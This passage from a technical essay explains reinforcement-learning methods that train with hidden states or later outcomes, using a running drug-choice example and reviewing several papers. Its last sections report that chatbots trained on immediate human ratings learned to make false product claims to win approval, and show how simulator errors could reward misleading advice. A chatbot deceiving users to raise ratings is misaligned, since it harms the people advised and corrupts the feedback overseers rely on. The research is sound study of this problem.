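Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state helps the critic with both inputs beat the one with only the history by serving as a *feature*, a convenient summary of the history. A neural network may have difficulty inferring the agent's likely position from a long series of observations, and a state drawn from the belief is a strong hint. Baisero and Amato argue that the state does not make the critic's values more informative, because the policy gradient needs only V(h), which both critics provide on average. Any other state drawn at random from the belief would give estimates with the same average and variance.

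Their argument holds once the critic has learned V(h, s) exactly, but the drug example suggests that the true state does more than this during learning. All new patients have the same history, so there is nothing to summarise. If the developer replaced each patient's condition with one drawn at random from the belief, the replacement would not help predict that patient's response to drug A. The critic would learn to ignore it and would have to average over many patients to reach an estimate of 20. With the true condition, it needs only two patients.

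*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* gives a general reason for this. Future reward varies less on average, or at least no more, given the history and a hidden fact than given the history alone, so the critic has a less noisy target to learn. Both explanations could be right, and a developer could compare them by training critics on Heaven-Hell with true states and with randomly drawn ones.

### Errors from a limited memory

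A real agent cannot store an ever-growing history, so it compresses the history into a fixed-size memory z. This can cause *aliasing*, where the same memory corresponds to different beliefs. For example, an agent that remembers only its last few observations will forget what the priest told it.

Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, studied how aliasing affects the critic. Without the state, the probability of the agent's next memory can depend on events that its current memory no longer records. A critic that learns from its own estimates at later steps can then converge to the wrong values, however much data it has. A critic given both the state and the memory avoids this problem, because together they contain everything needed to predict the next state and memory.

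They derived upper limits on the error of each kind of critic. Both limits include one term for the finite amount of training, one for the limited flexibility of the critic, and one for differences between the situations it learns from and those it uses to check its estimates. The training term shrinks as K^(−1/4), where K is the number of updates, so halving it takes 16 times as many. The critic without the state has an additional term,

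(2 / (1 − γ)) × ‖ E[ Σₖ γᵏᵐ ‖b̂ₖₘ − bₖₘ‖ ] ‖,

where b is the belief given the full history, b̂ is the belief given only the memory, and m is the number of steps between the estimates that the critic compares. More training does not reduce this term. It is zero for the critic that receives the state, and so is a similar term in the limit on the final policy's performance.

These upper limits are too loose to be useful predictions. If γ is 0.99, m is 1 and the two beliefs always differ by 0.1, the aliasing term is 2,000, but with rewards between 0 and 1 no value can exceed 100. A smaller upper limit also does not prove that a method learns faster. Another term, the error in fitting the actor's updates to the critic's judgements, may be larger with the better-informed critic because its judgements vary with a state the actor cannot see. The analysis also covers only linear critics and a fixed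 rule for updating the memory, whereas most current agents learn what to remember.

A better-informed critic does not improve the agent's memory either. Lambrechts and colleagues compare the trained policy with the best policy that uses the same memory. If that memory cannot hold the priest's answer, the critic can correctly estimate how much reward the agent will lose, but the agent will still have to guess at the fork.

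### Averaging the critic's estimates over the belief

Cai and colleagues show that training can require a very large number of episodes even when the critic is unbiased. They consider problems in which observations give some information about the state but do not always identify it. Under standard assumptions about what computers can do efficiently, the computation needed to find a near-optimal policy for these problems grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. The plain method does only a limited amount of computation per episode, because it updates the policy only for the histories in that episode, so the number of episodes must also grow faster than any polynomial.

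They get round this by doing more computation with each batch of data. Their method uses the simulator to learn an approximate belief b̂(s | z), and averages the critic's estimates over it before changing the policy:

π_new(a | z) ∝ π_old(a | z) exp( η Σₛ b̂(s | z) Q(z, s, a) ),

where η sets the size of the change. The update covers every possible memory, including those that did not occur in the latest episodes. In the doctor's problem, drug C has the highest average, so it gains at every update, whichever patients happened to come in.

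The number of episodes needed is now polynomial in the number of states, actions, observations and steps in the task, H. Errors in the learned belief can lower the final reward by an amount proportional to H² times the average error. The computation can still be very large, because the method needs a longer memory when observations are less informative about the state. If observations distinguish states half as well, by Cai and colleagues' measure, the memory must be 16 times longer. With three possible observations and two actions, a ten-step memory has about 60 million possible contents.

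Their experiments used small artificial problems with two or three states. On one ten-step problem in which the history always reveals the state, the average reward was 7.10 with the belief-weighted method, 6.41 with the plain method and 7.26 with copying an expert. Copying did well, as one might expect when the student can work out everything the expert knows. On a five-step problem, all three were within 0.1 of each other. On randomly generated problems where the history might not reveal the state, the belief-weighted method and a related one achieved higher rewards than the plain method in fewer episodes. But the belief-weighted method also rewards the agent for exploring, so averaging over the belief may not explain the whole improvement. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that applying the method to large problems with neural networks would take considerable further work.

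### Choosing what the critic receives

Developers do not always have the full state to give the critic. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* extends the proof of unbiasedness to critics that instead use any signal i that depends on the state. The critic learns V(h, i), whose average given the history h is still V(h), so the average policy update stays the same.

The signal can even be the action a better-informed expert would take. In the doctor's problem, the critic could receive the colleague's drug recommendation. This would reveal the condition and help the critic predict the result, but the program would not have to copy the recommendation and could still learn to give drug C.

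The researchers propose two ways to decide whether a signal is worth using. Before training, the developer can collect episodes with a random policy and remove from both the signal and the total reward whatever the agent's history and action already predict. If the remainders are statistically related, the signal contains useful information. For a program that gives drugs at random, a rash that indicates the condition should pass this test, but the patient's shoe size should not. The developer can also train one critic with the signal and one without it, and check which predicts future rewards more accurately.

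They tried both tests on an artificial problem with five state features. The agent saw features 1 and 2, but the reward depended almost entirely on features 4 and 5. Training with a critic that had no privileged signal gave an average score of 106,000, where the score is the total reward accumulated in evaluations throughout training. Adding feature 4 alone gave 108,000, adding feature 5 alone gave 110,000, and adding both gave 123,000. With all five features the score was 119,000. Scores varied by roughly 16,000 to 20,000 between runs and there were only ten runs, so the difference between 123,000 and 119,000 could easily be chance. Signals that included feature 4 had the strongest results on both tests, but on average only the signal with features 4 and 5 and without feature 3 passed both at the 5% level.

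On 12 benchmark tasks, critics with a selected signal often matched or beat critics with the full state. On Heaven-Hell, the full state was slightly better. On Concentration, a card-matching task, the critic with the full state had trouble learning, possibly because the state contained many irrelevant details. On Repeat First, a simple memory task, a critic with no privileged information did best. Concentration and Repeat First belong to a group of six tasks for which the researchers show only the most successful choice of signal. This makes their method look somewhat better than it would with a signal chosen in advance.

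### Learning to look around

Better-informed critics can also help robots learn *active perception*, which means moving to see or feel something they need to know. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) presents *asymmetric advantage-weighted regression* (AAWR), a form of behaviour cloning that weights some recorded actions more than others and uses privileged observations during training. The researchers derive a justification for the method in POMDPs and report that robots learned active perception with it in eight simulated and real tasks. They have not yet shown how well it works on longer tasks, where a robot may have to gather information several times.

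Ordinary advantage-weighted regression weights each recorded action by exp(A/β), where A is the action's *advantage*, the amount by which its value exceeds the policy's average, and β controls how strongly the method favours better actions. If a robot looked behind an obstacle and then did well, that look gets a large weight.

Exponential weighting adds a risk when the advantage depends on hidden facts. The proof that a better-informed critic is unbiased relies on updates being proportional to Q, and the average of the exponentiated advantages is not the exponential of the average advantage. Large advantages count for far more than large disadvantages, so the weights can favour actions that gamble on the hidden facts.

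Suppose the doctor's program learns from records in which each drug was given equally often in both conditions. If the developer sets β to 20 and calculates each weight from the patient's true condition, the program learns to give drug A 44% of the time, drug B 29% and drug C 27%. If the developer instead averages the advantages over the belief before taking the exponential, as Cai and colleagues do with their critic's estimates, the program learns to give drug C 95% of the time. A larger β reduces the problem. When β is 100, the program gives drug C most often, 42% of the time, even with weights based on the true condition.

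## Using later events to decide which actions deserve credit

An asymmetric critic uses facts that were already true when the agent acted. Training can also use what happened afterwards, but results depend on luck as well as on the agent's choice. Suppose the doctor's patients had condition 1 with probability 0.95 instead of 0.6. Drug A would then average 90 and be a better choice than drug C, but it would still harm one patient in twenty, and each of those results would make a correct decision look wrong. These errors average out over many patients, but after 20 patients the average result for drug A would typically be off by about 10 points, which is as large as its lead over drug C.

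*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with a football match. A new player, Alice, plays badly, but her team wins because her team-mate Megan is very good. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, ordinary training makes everything Alice did more likely. Alice could not have known beforehand how good Megan was, but she knows after the match, so she can work out that her team would probably have won anyway and that her play deserves little credit.

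### Subtracting the luck

A simple policy gradient method multiplies ∇ log π(a | h) by G − V(h), where G is the total reward that followed the action. V(h) serves as a *baseline*, an estimate of what to expect, so that an action gains only if things went better than expected. Mesnard and colleagues replace it with V(h, φ), the average reward given the history and a *hindsight variable* φ, which can be any summary of what happened later. The update becomes

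∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) (Gₜ − V(hₜ, φₜ)) ].

They prove that this equals the ordinary policy gradient if φ is independent of the action given the history. In other words, someone who knows h must not be able to guess the action any better after learning φ. The baseline then has no effect on the average update, because for any fixed φ

Σₐ π(a | h) ∇ log π(a | h) V(h, φ) = V(h, φ) ∇ Σₐ π(a | h) = 0,

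since the probabilities always sum to 1. The average squared size of G − V(h, φ) is also no larger than that of G − V(h). Megan's skill meets the condition because Alice's play did not affect it. The final score does not.

The doctor's program shows what goes wrong when the condition fails. Suppose it gives drugs A and C equally often, so that V(h) is 50. The table shows how much each result exceeds each of three possible baselines.

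| Drug and condition | History only | History and condition | History and whether the patient improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, condition 1 (0.6) | +50 | +10 | +12.5 |
| Drug A, condition 2 (0.4) | −150 | −90 | 0 |
| Drug A, average | −30 | −30 | +7.5 |
| Drug C, condition 1 (0.6) | +30 | −10 | −7.5 |
| Drug C, condition 2 (0.4) | +30 | +90 | −7.5 |
| Drug C, average | +30 | +30 | −7.5 |

The condition is a safe hindsight variable, so using it leaves the averages unchanged, as it did for the better-informed critic. The average squared value falls from 5,700 to 3,300. Whether the patient improved is not a safe variable, because only drug A ever does harm. The baseline for harmed patients becomes −100, so the harm doesn't count against drug A, and training makes the program more likely to choose it. If φ were the exact result, the baseline would always equal G and the program would learn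 nothing.

Mesnard and colleagues also give a version that corrects for a φ that depends on the action. It subtracts

[π(a | h) / P(a | h, φ)] V(h, φ),

where P(a | h, φ) is the probability that the agent took action a, given the history and what happened later. This version is valid only if no value of φ rules out an action that the policy might have taken. In the drug example, harm rules out drug C. The correction would make training favour C again, but by 40 points instead of the true 60. It can also add noise of its own.

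Developers can sometimes choose a safe φ by hand, such as what an opponent could see in a game of StarCraft II. Otherwise, Mesnard and colleagues train a network to produce φ from the whole episode. Training rewards this network when φ helps the baseline predict G, and penalises it when φ helps a second network guess the action.

The researchers tested this on a problem in which the agent sees a number between −10 and 10 and tries to choose the same number. Random noise affects the reward, and the agent then receives feedback that depends on the number, its choice and the noise. Adding more noise badly damaged ordinary training but had little effect on the new method. With almost no noise, the new method did somewhat worse, because φ still contained a little information about the action, so the baseline subtracted part of the agent's own effect as if it were chance. Weakening the penalty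 that keeps φ independent of the action sharply reduced performance.

In a harder test, the agent could pick up a key in one room, collect ten apples in the next, and use the key to open a door worth 1 point. The apples were worth either 1 point each or 10 points each, at random, so the total could vary by 90 points for reasons unrelated to the key. The new method learned quickly and consistently to fetch the key. An ordinary actor-critic needed about 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time. When apples were always worth 1 point, both methods solved the task.

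### How much an action contributed to the outcome

An earlier method works backwards from the outcome. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, train a network to estimate P(a | h, z), the probability that the agent took action a given that the total reward was z. The credit for the action is

(1 − π(a | h) / P(a | h, z)) z.

If every action was equally likely to lead to z, then P(a | h, z) equals π(a | h) and the credit is zero.

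Suppose the doctor's program gives drugs A and B equally often. When a patient gains 100, the probability that the drug was A is 0.6, so drug A gets (1 − 0.5/0.6) × 100, or about 16.7. When a patient loses 100, the probability that the drug was A is 0.4, so A gets (1 − 0.5/0.4) × (−100) = 25. Drug A gets positive credit even for patients who lose, because drug B would have been more likely to harm them. Drug A's average credit is 20, which is exactly how much better its average result is than the program's.

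This formula is a special case of the corrected baseline above, with the total reward as the hindsight variable, so it has the same limitation. Harutyunyan and colleagues assume that any action could have led to any total that occurs. This assumption fails when the program chooses between drugs A and C, because the total always shows which drug it gave. The formula then reduces to (1 − π(a | h)) z. When the program gives A to 20% of patients, the average credit is 0.8 × 20 = 16 for A and 0.2 × 80 = 16 for C. Because these are equal, the program would settle at this split and earn 68 on average, although always giving C would earn 80. Random variation in each patient's response could fix this by making the totals overlap.

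A second version uses later states instead of the total. It multiplies each later reward by P(a | h, s′) / π(a | h), where s′ is the state in which the reward arrived. If the action made no difference to reaching s′, the ratio is 1 and that reward does not affect the comparison between actions. One episode can update the estimated value of every action, including those the agent did not take. However, both versions depend on accurate estimates of P. Mesnard and colleagues report that both performed poorly on the key-and-door task even when the apples had a fixed value, and suggest that errors in these estimates may be why.

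### Learning from the lucky cases

Both approaches learn from failures as well as successes. Another family of methods trains the agent to imitate whatever preceded a good outcome. In a *return-conditioned policy*, such as Decision Transformer, a network learns to predict the recorded action from the history and the total reward R that followed in the episode. At deployment, the developer sets R to a high value and the agent takes the action the network predicts.

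If π_D is the policy that produced the records, the network learns

P(a | h, R) = π_D(a | h) P(R | h, a) / Σₐ′ π_D(a′ | h) P(R | h, a′).

This is the probability that action a came before reward R, which can be high even if a usually leads to something much worse.

Suppose doctors gave drugs A and C equally often in the records. If the developer asks for a reward of 100, the program always gives A, because only A ever earned 100, but its average reward is 20. If the developer asks for 80 or more, the matching records are the successful uses of A, which make up 30% of all patients given either drug, and the uses of C, which make up 50%. The program therefore gives A with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and averages 57.5. More records would not change these figures. If the developer asks for exactly 80, the program always gives C and earns 80, but a developer who did not already know the answer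 would have no reason to ask for less than the highest reward on record.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) explain in *You Can't Count on Luck* that a policy trained in this way reliably achieves a requested goal if and only if selecting the episodes that achieved it leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. This assumes that the records contain such episodes. Selecting patients who scored 80 keeps the usual mix of conditions, but selecting those who scored 100 after drug A leaves only patients with condition 1. Most standard tests for these methods use environments with little or no randomness, where a successful series of actions will succeed again if repeated, so the problem rarely shows up.

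In the simplest test, one action always earns 1 point and two others are gambles that lose on average. One gamble earns 1 point half the time but averages −2.5. In records where the agent chose at random, this gamble produced a third of the episodes that earned 1 point. A policy conditioned on earning 1 point therefore picks it a third of the time and averages −2.5/3 + 2/3, or about −0.17.

With their proposed fix, ESPER, the user requests an average reward instead of an actual one. A network first sorts episodes into clusters. Training rewards the network if the clusters help to predict the agent's actions, and penalises it if they help to predict how the environment responded. ESPER then replaces each episode's reward with the average for its cluster and trains the policy as before. With the doctor's records, there would probably be one cluster for each drug, with averages of 20 and 80,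 so a request for 80 would produce drug C. This is close to the reverse of the method used by Mesnard and colleagues, whose hindsight variable describes the luck and leaves out the action.

ESPER earned the maximum of 1 point in the gambling test, while Decision Transformer averaged −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where success was worth 1 point, ESPER averaged 0.81 and Decision Transformer 0.57. Increasing the data from 250,000 steps to 5 million did not help the return-conditioned policy. ESPER also won almost every game of Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes left one column undefended. The paper lists Decision Transformer's average in that game as 0.8 in a table but at most 0.2 in the text.

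Conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also scored 1 in the gambling test and reached 0.7 in the game 2048. Developers can therefore avoid the problem without ESPER by using a method that learns from average results. Paster and colleagues add that ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment and that its clusters can vary between training runs.

### When luck is outside the agent's control

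Sometimes the agent cannot influence the luck at all. A cloud-computing company must choose which physical machine runs each customer's virtual machine, but this choice has little effect on what customers request next. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) studies problems like this, in which the developer also knows exactly how the system responds to each decision and request. The developer can then replay past demand and calculate what would have happened if the company had chosen differently.

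Copying whatever turned out best would still be a mistake. In one of their examples, a sailor chooses between two routes before knowing the wind. With an east wind, which has a probability of 0.49, the first route takes 100 units of time and the second takes 1. With a west wind, they take 50 and 51. The first route is faster 51% of the time but averages 74.5 units, compared with 26.5 for the second.

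In each training round, *Hindsight Learning* runs the current policy in a simulator on a recorded sequence of demand. At each state the policy reaches, a planning program with access to the rest of the sequence scores every possible action by the most reward that could still follow. The policy then trains on these scores. After training, it runs without the planner or any information about future demand.

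Averaged over the possible demand sequences, the score for action a in state s is

Q†(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, ξₜ) + W(s′, ξₜ₊₁, ξₜ₊₂, …) ],

where ξₜ is the demand at step t, s′ is the next state, and W is the best total that an agent could earn from there if it knew all later demand. This is the assumption behind QMDP, applied to the future, so the scores can be too high. That causes no harm if they are too high by the same amount for every action. Sinclair and colleagues define *hindsight bias* as

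[Q†(s, a†) − Q\*(s, a†)] − [Q†(s, a\*) − Q\*(s, a\*)],

where Q\* is the correct value, a\* is the best action and a† is the action with the highest score. They prove that a policy that always follows these scores loses at most the sum of the average hindsight biases in the states it visits.

The bias can be large enough to change a decision. Suppose an agent is offered three items in turn, may accept only one, and must decide on each without seeing its value. The first is worth 0.5 on average and the other two 0.45 each. After rejecting the first item, a planner that knows the values would take the better of the other two, which is worth 0.6 on average. Hindsight Learning therefore trains the agent to reject the first item, so it gets 0.45 on average instead of 0.5. The total loss grows in proportion to the number of times the agent faces this choice.

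For many resource problems, the bias is small. Sinclair and colleagues prove that when items of random sizes arrive independently and the agent must pack them into as few bins as possible, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however many items arrive. They also tested a hiring problem in which an employer sees ten candidates one at a time and can hire six. After training on a single recorded sequence, Hindsight Learning came within about 2% of the best possible policy, while ordinary reinforcement learning fell 25% short, the same as hiring the first six candidates.

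The researchers then simulated a cloud service with 80 physical machines, using real requests from Microsoft's Azure service. They compared each method with Best Fit, a common rule that puts each new virtual machine where it will leave the least unused capacity. The two versions of Hindsight Learning used an average of 4.33 and 3.71 fewer machines than Best Fit. A planner that knew all future requests could have saved at most 4.96. Three standard reinforcement learning methods used 0.50 to 0.64 more machines than Best Fit. A policy gradient method whose baseline included future requests did about as well as Best Fit. In this test, accepting some bias therefore worked better than using later events only to reduce noise.

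The policy had an advantage in this simulation because it knew how long each virtual machine would run. In a more realistic test on five larger clusters, it did not have this information, and the planning problem was so large that the researchers had to use an approximate planner. Hindsight Learning saved between 0.02 and 3.20 machines, a statistically significant improvement on three of the five clusters. The savings were at most 0.7%, but Sinclair and colleagues cite an estimate that using resources 1% more efficiently could save a large cloud provider about $100 million a year. Each cluster had only one test record, covering 44 days, and the tests replayed past demand instead of running the policy on a live service.

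### Revealing the state after each episode

In the cloud problem, the company eventually sees all the demand whatever it does. In many other problems, what the agent finds out depends on its actions. A doctor who always gives drug C never learns which condition her patients had, so she cannot learn how common each condition is. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) studies what an agent gains from learning the true states at the end of each training episode. The doctor would then learn each patient's condition even after giving drug C.

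Their method, HOP-B, counts how often each action leads from one state to another and how often each state produces each observation. It uses these counts to build a model of the problem, then computes the best policy for the model, with a bonus for visiting states it has rarely seen. It runs this policy for one episode without access to the states, receives them afterwards, and updates the counts.

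Ignoring logarithmic factors and less important terms, the number of episodes this method needs to come within ε of the best possible policy is at most proportional to

(XYH⁵ + XAH⁴) / ε²,

where X is the number of states, Y the number of observations, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. Without the revealed states, the number can grow exponentially with H. Earlier guarantees avoided this by assuming that observations contain enough information about the state, but Lee and colleagues need no such assumption. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method needs a number of episodes at least proportional to XY/ε².

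That worst-case minimum number of episodes is the same if the developer can see the state at every step, as in a simulator, rather than later. The final policy will see only observations, so the developer still needs enough examples to learn what each observation implies about the state.

Revealing the states does not make it easier to compute a policy once the model is known. HOP-B assumes that a planning program can find the best policy for its model in every round. Finding that policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. No efficient general method is known. Even if the developer knows every probability exactly, a policy for a ten-step task with ten possible observations may have to specify what to do after ten billion different sequences of observations. Cai and colleagues point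 out that learning the best policy from revealed states is no easier than this planning problem without further assumptions. Even if the real problem has informative observations that would make planning easier, the estimated model may not have them early in training, when the counts are still small.

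## Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation

A program that gives advice often has no measured result, such as a count of machines saved, to use as a reward. Developers usually train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which evaluators' ratings or comparisons of answers supply the reward. Evaluators normally judge the answers as soon as a conversation ends, before anyone has acted on the advice. They must therefore predict how the advice will turn out, and their predictions are affected by what the chatbot has just told them.

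Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this teaches chatbots to raise false hopes. In their main example, a chatbot helps a customer choose a television. A customer who needs 8K resolution is pleased to hear that the cheapest model has it, and rates the conversation highly whether or not the claim is true. Under ordinary RLHF, the customer judges the conversation without the product data that the chatbot has. Their alternative, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), simulates what happens after the conversation and collects a judgement only after the evaluator has seen the result, including whether the television has 8K resolution.

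### Foresight and hindsight value

Suppose the conversation ends at step k. The world is then in state sₖ and the user is in an internal state zₖ, which covers everything she now believes and intends. Her expected utility over the next N steps is

EU(sₖ, zₖ) = E[ γᵏ r(sₖ, aₖ) + … + γᵏ⁺ᴺ r(sₖ₊ₙ, aₖ₊ₙ) ],

where the last subscripts stand for step k + N and the actions are the user's own. The *foresight value* of the conversation is the average of this quantity under the user's belief:

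V_foresight = Σₛ b_user(s | zₖ) EU(s, zₖ).

The *expected hindsight value* is the average under the belief of a *world model*, the program that simulates outcomes:

V_hindsight = Σₛ b_model(s) EU(s, zₖ).

The two formulas differ only in whose belief about the world they use. Both include zₖ inside EU, because advice is supposed to influence what the user does. But advice can also raise the foresight value by making the user more optimistic. It cannot raise the hindsight value in this way if the world model's belief does not depend on the conversation. If the world model is a language model, the developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

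Suppose the doctor's program now advises patients, who believe what it tells them and then choose for themselves. The program still cannot see the condition, and the world model correctly gives condition 1 a probability of 0.6.

| What the program tells the patient | What the patient does | Foresight value | Expected hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| She certainly has condition 1 | Takes drug A | 100 | 20 |
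| The odds are 0.6 to 0.4, and no test is available | Takes drug C | 80 | 80 |
| The odds are 0.6 to 0.4, and a test is available | Takes the test, then the matching drug | 95 | 95 |

A patient who rates the program immediately rates the bluff highest. With hindsight, the bluff's value falls from 100 to 20 and the test ranks highest. The two honest answers keep the same values, because the beliefs of a patient who knows the true odds match the world model's predictions.

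### From a conversation to a training signal

In the shopping experiments, the chatbot receives the prices and features of three products. A second language model plays a customer with one essential requirement, who cannot see the features and sometimes cannot see the prices. After the conversation, the customer reasons in writing and then buys one product or nothing. The world model provides the result, such as whether the purchased item has the required feature. The customer then judges the service, having seen both the conversation and the result. To produce a comparison, the customer visits two stores and chooses the one with the more satisfactory service.

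The researchers turn these comparisons into training in two ways. With *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), they first fit a reward model to the comparisons and then adjust the chatbot to

maximise E[ r̂(x, y) − λ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ],

where x is the prompt, y is the chatbot's reply, r̂ is the reward model's score and π_ref is the chatbot as it was before this stage. The second term discourages large departures from the chatbot's earlier behaviour, and λ sets its strength. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) needs no separate reward model. If the customer preferred reply y₊ to reply y₋, it minimises

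−log σ( λ log[π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)] − λ log[π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)] ),

which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

Neither formula contains the simulated result, which affects training only by changing which reply the customer prefers. So if the chatbot's data does not distinguish two products, training averages over what happened to the customers who bought them, as it does with other hidden facts.

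*Partial hindsight* reveals limited information about the result, just as a buyer in a real shop finds out only about the item she bought. *Oracle hindsight* reveals everything, including how the other products would have compared.

Developers could also wait for real results. The abstract of an early version of *RLHS*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, emphasises the benefits of simply delaying human feedback. Simulation removes the wait and avoids exposing real people to the consequences of bad advice during training.

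### What the theory guarantees

The theoretical appendix asks how far into the future the evaluator has to see. Let ΔU be the true difference in long-run utility between two chatbots, and let ΔU_N be the difference when the evaluator counts only the first N steps after the conversation. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, then

|ΔU_N − ΔU| ≤ γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

The right-hand side is the largest possible total of the uncounted later rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is 9 when N is 0, about 1.1 when N is 20 and less than 0.05 when N is 50.

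The main theorem applies this limit to comparisons. It assumes a *Boltzmann-rational* evaluator, who prefers a result worth R to one worth R′ with probability σ(β(R − R′)), where a larger β means more consistent choices. With N steps of hindsight, her probability of preferring the first result lies within

σ( β( R − R′ ± γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ) ) ).

With enough hindsight, she therefore chooses almost exactly as she would if she could see the entire future.

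In an earlier version of the paper, Liang and colleagues also explicitly assume that the evaluator accurately judges all the rewards received so far and that the chatbot's output does not change how the world responds to the user's actions. The limit contains no term for simulator error, so the theorem covers outcomes that come too late to count but not outcomes that the simulator predicts incorrectly.

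The theorem also has little bearing on the researchers' original problem. They treat ordinary RLHF as the case where N is 0, as if an evaluator who answers at once ignored the future. But the television customer does think about the future when she gives her rating, and her mistake is to believe what the chatbot tells her about it. In the shopping task, the whole reward arrives with the purchase, so one step of hindsight is enough. The better argument for RLHS comes from the definitions, under which the chatbot can influence one belief and not the other.

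Even an evaluator who sees everything may teach the wrong lesson if she only makes comparisons. Drug A gives a better result than drug C for 60% of patients, so she would favor it in most comparisons if she always chose the better result, even though it badly harms the other 40%. Inconsistent choices can help here. She almost never prefers drug A when it does harm, but its advantage in the other cases is only 20 points. If she chooses drug A in fewer than about five in six of those cases, she prefers drug C in most comparisons overall.

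### Learning from a simulator that is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to manipulate a world model's inaccuracies, because they do not depend on what the chatbot writes. They are right that the chatbot cannot change these inaccuracies, but training can still exploit them.

Suppose the world model wrongly gives condition 1 a probability of 0.95. In the simulation, drug A averages 90 and drug C averages 80, so the chatbot gets more reward when patients take A. In reality, A averages 20. A patient who hears the true odds will choose C, but the chatbot can persuade her to take A by telling her that condition 1 is almost certain. The simulator's error therefore rewards the chatbot for misleading the patient, even though the chatbot cannot affect that error.

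This case requires the chatbot to know the odds better than the simulator does. The researchers also consider outcomes drawn from the chatbot's own world model, where the chatbot and the simulator might share the same mistake. The chatbot would then give its honest opinion that condition 1 is almost certain, and the simulated patients would do well. Many real patients taking drug A would get worse, which would soon reveal the error, but simulated results cannot reveal it because they contain no information about the world that the simulator lacks.

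The evaluator still remembers the conversation when she judges the result, so a friendly or confident manner may also improve her verdict directly. A customer who buys nothing never finds out whether the chatbot was right to tell her that no product met her needs.

The simulator's task in the shopping experiments is easy. It has to report whether a product has a certain feature, and each scenario includes a table of features. The researchers expect the feedback to improve as world models become more accurate. That is plausible, but predicting the effects of medical or financial advice would be much harder.

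### Results in the shopping task

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two fairly small language models from Meta. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and provided the feedback. For each chatbot, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. They tested the trained chatbots on 1,200 further scenarios.

The customer's true utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys an item without the required feature. If she buys a suitable item and has no preference about price, it is 1. If she buys a suitable item but wanted the cheapest one, it is the cheapest one's price divided by the price she paid.

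As training on immediate feedback progressed, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. For Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, the average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71, so customers would have been much better off buying nothing. With partial hindsight, ratings remained high and true utility rose to 0.18. Oracle hindsight also aligned ratings with utility. The gap between ratings and utility under immediate feedback was larger with PPO than with DPO, and partial hindsight reduced it with both methods.

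The comparison is fair in that the simulated customers who trained the two chatbots differed only in whether they saw the result. But whether a television has 8K resolution is already settled when the chatbot recommends it, so an evaluator with the product table could catch the lie immediately. The experiment therefore shows the value of telling the evaluator a hidden fact, which simulation is one way to do, but not that the evaluator has to see what happens afterwards. Simulation would matter more when no table contains the relevant fact, but the simulator is also more likely to be wrong in those cases.

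The researchers then recruited 200 people in the United States to use chatbots based on Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO. In each of ten scenarios, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used the one trained on partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

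| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were nearly the same for both chatbots, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the more useful one. Ratings for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with true utility, but ratings for the other chatbot did. The rate of false claims across the ten scenarios was 80% for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 0% for the other.

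The differences are large, and they come from people rather than another language model. But the participants spent no money, the researchers chose requirements for them, and the chatbots' replies were generated in advance. Ten scenarios are also a small sample of shopping problems, no matter how many people respond to each one.

A separate study tested whether the simulated customer behaved like real ones. Thirty people evaluated each of ten scenarios from the training set. In all ten, the simulated customer agreed with the majority about which store was better, and its actions matched people's actions 95% of the time. This supports its use in simple shopping decisions, but is weaker evidence for its use in advice where people disagree about what counts as a good result. The researchers suggest that future simulations should account for differences in users' preferences, expertise and tolerance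 for risk.

### Other kinds of advice and general truthfulness

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the version that appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, adds restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. It reports that hindsight simulation substantially improved on RLHF across the three settings, in experiments and in human evaluations.

Training on one kind of advice also affected truthfulness on other topics. In the 2025 experiments, chatbots trained only on shopping conversations were tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers from language models. They had to choose between one true and one false answer to each question. Those trained on partial hindsight did better than the original models, and those trained on immediate feedback did worse. The 2026 version adds HaluEval, which tests for invented information,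 and TrustLLM, which covers several aspects of trustworthiness. The chatbots trained with hindsight consistently outperformed the baselines, and the harm from ordinary RLHF extended beyond the training task.

It is surprising that training on conversations about household goods should affect answers to general questions. Perhaps it changes a broad tendency to tell people what they want to hear. However, the two-answer version of TruthfulQA does not let a model say that it does not know, so a chatbot could improve its score by choosing true statements more often and still bluff when it has no information.

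### When a feature is not specified

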